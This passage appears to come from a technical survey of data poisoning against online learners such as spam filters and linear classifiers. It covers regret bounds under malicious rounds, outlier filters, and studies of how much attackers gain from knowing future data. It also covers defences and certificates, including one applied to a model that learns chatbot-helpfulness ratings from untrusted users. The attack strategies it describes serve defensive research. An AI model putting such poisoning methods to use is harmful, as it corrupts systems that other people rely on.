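Each term of the second sum is at least $-1$, so that sum is at least $-\varepsilon T$. Moving it to the right and dividing by the $(1-\varepsilon)T$ clean rounds gives

$$\text{average excess loss on clean rounds} \le \frac{R/T + \varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

The attacker's knowledge affects this bound only through $R$. If the regret bound holds against an attacker who sees the current model, this bound does too. External regret is also a fair comparison on the clean samples if they don't change in response to the classifier.

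If 1% of rounds are malicious and the regret is 0.01 per round, the excess is at most about 2%. If half the rounds are malicious, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, the bound is at least 1 and gives no guarantee.

The bound is nearly tight. Suppose 1,000 emails look identical to the filter. Of these, 900 are clean (495 spam and 405 legitimate), and an attacker added the other 100, all harmless. The whole stream then has 495 spam messages and 505 legitimate ones, so "always pass" is the better constant rule. A learner that follows this rule has no regret but is wrong on 55% of the clean mail, while "always flag" would have been wrong on 45%. The excess error is 10 percentage points, and the bound is 11.1. If the clean mail had instead contained 500 spam and 400 legitimate messages, the two rules would have tied on the whole stream, and the excess error of "always pass" would have equaled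 the bound.

Every label in this example is correct, so checking labels wouldn't help. The exponentially weighted forecaster also fails. Given a million emails in the same proportions and in random order, it passes nearly every email for most of the run.

The bound also limits only the average loss. If one correspondent sends 0.1% of the clean mail, a filter could block all of that person's mail and add 0.001 to the average loss. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* studies attackers with similarly narrow aims, who corrupt part of a training set to cause an error on one test point they know in advance.

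 As *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) points out, this breaks the usual assumption that the training data and the test example are independent.

### Samples with very large losses

If losses can reach $M$ instead of 1, the $\varepsilon$ in the numerator becomes $M\varepsilon$. For hinge and similar losses, $M$ grows with the size of the features, so a few extreme samples can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. Van Erven, Sachs and colleagues (2021) address this in *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers* by adding a filter to an ordinary online learner. They measure "robust regret", which counts only the clean rounds, and assume that at most $k$ rounds are outliers, which can be of any size.

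The filter keeps a list of the $k+1$ longest gradients so far. It skips the update if the new gradient is more than twice as long as the shortest one on the list. At least one gradient on a full list comes from a clean round, so the shortest has length at most $G$, the length of the longest clean gradient. The learner therefore never trains on a gradient longer than $2G$. The filter also skips some clean rounds, but the shortest entry at least doubles in length with every $k+1$ skipped rounds. The total length of the skipped clean gradients is therefore at most $2G(k+1)$, however many rounds there are.

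With gradient descent as the learner and $D$ as the largest distance between two allowed models, robust regret is at most

$$2DG\left(\sqrt T + 2k + \sqrt k + 2\right).$$

For $D = 2$, $G = 1$ and a million rounds, this is about 0.012 per round with 1,000 outliers and 0.81 with 100,000. The learner must know an upper limit on $k$ in advance. *LEARN* (2024) removes this requirement by changing the loss function, and also lets the benchmark change over time.

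In general, no method can avoid the term proportional to $k$. Van Erven and colleagues prove this even for clean samples that are independent random draws, and for strongly convex losses. They find an exception when the outliers are the most extreme draws from a stable distribution. Regret on the other rounds can then be sub-linear even if a fixed share of rounds are outliers. The exception covers faulty sensors and heavy-tailed data, but not attackers who make their samples look ordinary.

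### What attackers gain from knowing more

Between 2018 and 2023, several studies simulated attackers who poison an online learner's data. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* gave the attacker the entire stream in advance and let it change a limited number of samples, within a fixed range. The learner was a logistic regression model trained by gradient descent on streams of 400 samples, from four data sets that included handwritten digits and spam. Without an attack, its accuracy was above 90%.

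Attackers who considered the order of the samples did more damage than those who ignored it or only flipped labels. The final model also seemed easier to damage than the run as a whole, and learners whose step size shrank quickly were especially vulnerable. The paper's explanation is that a few samples largely determine the model in these cases.

A regret bound guarantees little about the final model. If a filter misclassifies everything in the last 1,000 of a million rounds, this adds at most 0.001 to its regret per round. The paper suggests averaging recent models instead of using the latest one, but does not test this. Averaging all the models from the run has some theoretical support. Suppose the clean samples are random draws, each round is malicious with probability $\varepsilon$, and the loss is convex. The expected excess loss of the average model on a new clean sample is then at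 most $(R/T+\varepsilon)/(1-\varepsilon)$, by the same argument as before and Jensen's inequality.

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked how much the attacker needs to know about the data. Their attacker knows the learner's update rule and sees each sample as it arrives, but knows neither the future samples nor their distribution. It estimates the distribution from past samples and plans ahead. It may alter every sample, with a penalty that depends on the size of the change, so a bound based on the fraction of malicious samples gives no protection.

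In a simulated clustering task of 500 rounds, the attacker's total score combined its distance from its goal with a penalty for its changes, so lower was better. An attacker that did nothing scored 3,643, and one that minimised only its immediate score did little better, at 3,372. An attacker that planned ahead scored 1,265, compared with 1,256 for one that knew the whole stream. The paper calls this last attacker "clairvoyant", which here refers to knowledge of future samples, not of the current model. The results on ten real data sets were similar. The planning attacker matched the clairvoyant one on all seven data sets where it had enough computing time to look 80 rounds ahead.

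Short-sighted attackers did much better in *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023). On linear models with ten features, they did only slightly worse on average than attackers who knew the whole stream. They changed labels instead of features and looked only one step ahead, but they first used past data to calibrate how much weight to give that step's effect on the model. This calibration probably explains much of the difference from the earlier result.

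Margiotta and colleagues also found that accuracy can collapse suddenly. Suppose the attacker wants a linear model to give the opposite of every right answer, and $C$ sets the penalty for changing labels. With large batches of data, the model's weights settle at $1 - 2/(C+1)$ times their correct values. This factor is 0.05 at $C = 1.1$, where the model still classifies everything correctly, and −0.05 at $C = 0.9$, where every classification is wrong. The model fits the altered labels perfectly in both cases, so its loss on the data it receives is zero and its external regret stops growing.

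This attacker changes every label. If it can change only a share of the labels in each large batch, and changes them all in the same way, its effect shrinks in proportion to that share. To reverse the classifier, it must then control more than half the labels or send values more extreme than a full reversal. In experiments with images, accuracy also fell steeply beyond a critical attack strength for logistic regression and larger neural networks, none of which had a defence.

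These studies suggest that hiding future data gives little protection, although most of the learners were small and the attackers usually knew the update rule. But according to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), attackers who can't see a model may still damage it effectively by training a substitute. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) studies an attacker with a single pass over the training stream and no access to the trained model. It argues that most standard defences don't suit models that learn one task after another, because those defences assume that only a small fraction of the training data is poisoned.

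### Filters, certificates and their limits

The simplest defence is to discard suspicious samples before training. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) compares several such rules. The weakest limits the length of the feature vector. The strongest, called Slab, discards any sample that is too far from its own class's centre, measured along the line between the two class centres. The learner calculates the centres from an initial set of clean data that the attacker can't alter.

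In tests on four data sets with 10% of the stream malicious, Slab was the most effective defence overall. The rules usually worked best with thresholds that kept 70% to 90% of the clean samples. Stricter thresholds slowed learning, and looser ones let in too many malicious samples.

The harm an attacker can do also depends on the task. Wang and colleagues consider a learner with a fixed step size of 1 and an attacker who adds one sample for every ten clean ones. If each sample has one feature, 1 or −1, and its sign gives the label, the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean samples. If there are instead 10,000 features, and each clean sample has only one nonzero feature, whose sign gives the label, the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean samples. Each clean sample gives the learner information about only one weight, while a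 malicious sample can shift all 10,000 slightly.

This doesn't contradict the clean-data bound, because the learner minimises logistic loss, which can be far above 1. A model that classifies every clean sample with a margin of 1 needs 10,000 weights of 1, so its weight vector has length 100. A malicious sample of length 1 can then have a loss of about 100 under that model. If one sample in eleven is malicious, $M\varepsilon$ is about 9, which makes the bound useless.

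Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, instead calculate a limit on the learner's actual loss, without a benchmark. Each sample is malicious with probability $\varepsilon$, and the attacker sees the whole history of the model before choosing it. Take any bounded function $\lambda$ of the model $\theta$, and let $c$ be the largest possible value of

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] + \text{loss}(\theta) - \lambda(\theta),$$

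over all models $\theta$ and all malicious samples the attacker may send, where $\theta'$ is the next model. The expected loss in each round is then at most $c$ plus the expected fall in $\lambda$. Over many rounds the changes in $\lambda$ cancel, as the distances do in the proof for gradient descent, so the long-run average loss is at most $c$.

Suppose a learner estimates an average by moving 1% of the way towards each new sample. The clean samples have mean 0 and variance 1, and 5% of samples are malicious, with values between −10 and 10. Choosing $\lambda(\theta) = 100\,\theta^2$ gives an upper bound of 0.31 on the average squared error. An attacker who always sends 10 causes an error of 0.28, so the bound is close to the true worst case.

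For linear classifiers, Bose and colleagues compute such limits numerically and use them to choose the step size and the penalty on large weights. In tests on image data with 1% to 5% malicious samples, the loss stayed below the calculated limit under every attack they tried. They also applied the method to a simple model that predicts how helpful people will find a chatbot's answers, since the ratings it learns from may come from untrusted users. Extending the method to deep networks remains an open problem.

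Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study learners that receive a whole data set at a time and use a penalty to keep each new model close to the previous one. The attacker knows the current model and data. If it can poison a fixed share of the data sets and shift their average, no method of this kind can guarantee convergence to the right model, even when each attack is limited in size. As in the example of the 100 harmless emails, the learner can't distinguish the attacker's contribution from a real feature of the data.

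Hu and Duan find two more favourable cases. If the attacker adds only noise of limited size that averages to zero, the learner can still converge even when every data set is poisoned. If the attacker poisons only $K$ of $T$ data sets, the attacks can be of any size. The learner compares successive updates and discards the last two when they look inconsistent. For linear regression with poisoned labels, its error is of order $K^2/(\delta T)$, where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. In an image experiment with 10 of 100 data sets poisoned, the method detected every attack and kept accuracy close to the level without attacks. The theorem guarantees little at that scale, since $K^2/T$ is already 1.

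### Errors against the true labels

A learner can also receive wrong labels without any attack on the features, for instance when users report spam carelessly. External regret is then computed from the reported labels, but the provider cares about the true ones. *Robust Online Classification* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2023) counts errors against the true labels.

In the basic case, one of $N$ classifiers gives every true label, and an adversary chooses the samples. The learner sees each label only after a random flip, whose probability may vary from round to round but never exceeds a known limit $\eta < 1/2$. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz showed in 2009 that the expected number of true errors can be kept to

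$$\frac{\ln N}{1 - 2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}},$$

however long the run. With 1,024 classifiers and up to 20% of labels flipped, this is about 35 errors, even if a million rounds contain 200,000 wrong labels. At 40% it is about 343.

As Wu and colleagues point out, a sub-linear regret bound on the observed labels doesn't necessarily show how many true errors the learner makes. With random flips, it gives only a loose limit. Whenever the learner disagrees with the true classifier, its expected loss on the observed label is higher by at least $1 - 2\eta$, so a learner with regret $R$ makes at most $R/(1-2\eta)$ true errors on average. The exponentially weighted forecaster's regret bound of about 1,860 over a million rounds therefore allows about 3,100 true errors.

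Wu and colleagues' approach explains why the number of errors needn't grow with time. In the basic case, the learner estimates the probability that the observed label will be 1:

1. Each classifier $h$ predicts the probability $f_h = 1-\eta$ if it assigns label 1, and $f_h = \eta$ if it assigns label 0.
2. The learner's estimate $\hat p$ is a weighted average of these predictions, with weights that fall exponentially with each classifier's past squared errors. The curvature of squared loss limits the learner's regret to $2\ln N$, with no $\sqrt T$.
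3. The learner predicts 1 if $\hat p \ge 1/2$, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the true label is 0 and the observed label is 1 with probability $p \le \eta$. The learner's expected squared loss exceeds the true classifier's by

$$(\hat p - p)^2 - (\eta - p)^2 \ge (\hat p - \eta)^2 .$$

This quantity is never negative, and when the learner errs, $\hat p$ is at least $1/2$, so the quantity is at least $(1/2 - \eta)^2$. The same holds when the true label is 1. Each error therefore uses up at least $(1/2 - \eta)^2$ of a total of $2\ln N$, so the learner makes at most $8\ln N/(1-2\eta)^2$ errors on average. For 1,024 classifiers and $\eta = 0.2$, the bound is 154 errors, which is higher than the 2009 bound, but the proof is much simpler. The bound holds even if the adversary sees the model and the prediction, as long as it can't control the outcome of the random flip.

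The method extends to other kinds of noise, provided that different true labels always produce distinguishable distributions of observed labels. Wu and colleagues measure the difference between these distributions by the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. If this distance is always at least $\gamma$, the method makes at most order $(\ln N)^2/\gamma$ errors, and some classes force at least order $\ln N/\gamma$. For infinite classes of Littlestone dimension $d$ and two labels, the bound is of order $d^2(\log T)^2/\gamma$, which grows slowly with $T$.

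The limit on flips must hold for each sample separately. Suppose instead that an attacker can choose which 20% of all labels to reverse, and that two classifiers disagree on exactly 20% of the samples. By reversing the labels on those samples, the attacker can make either classifier look like the other. The learner can't tell whether the labels were reversed, so in one of the two cases it errs on at least half of those samples, or 10% of the stream.
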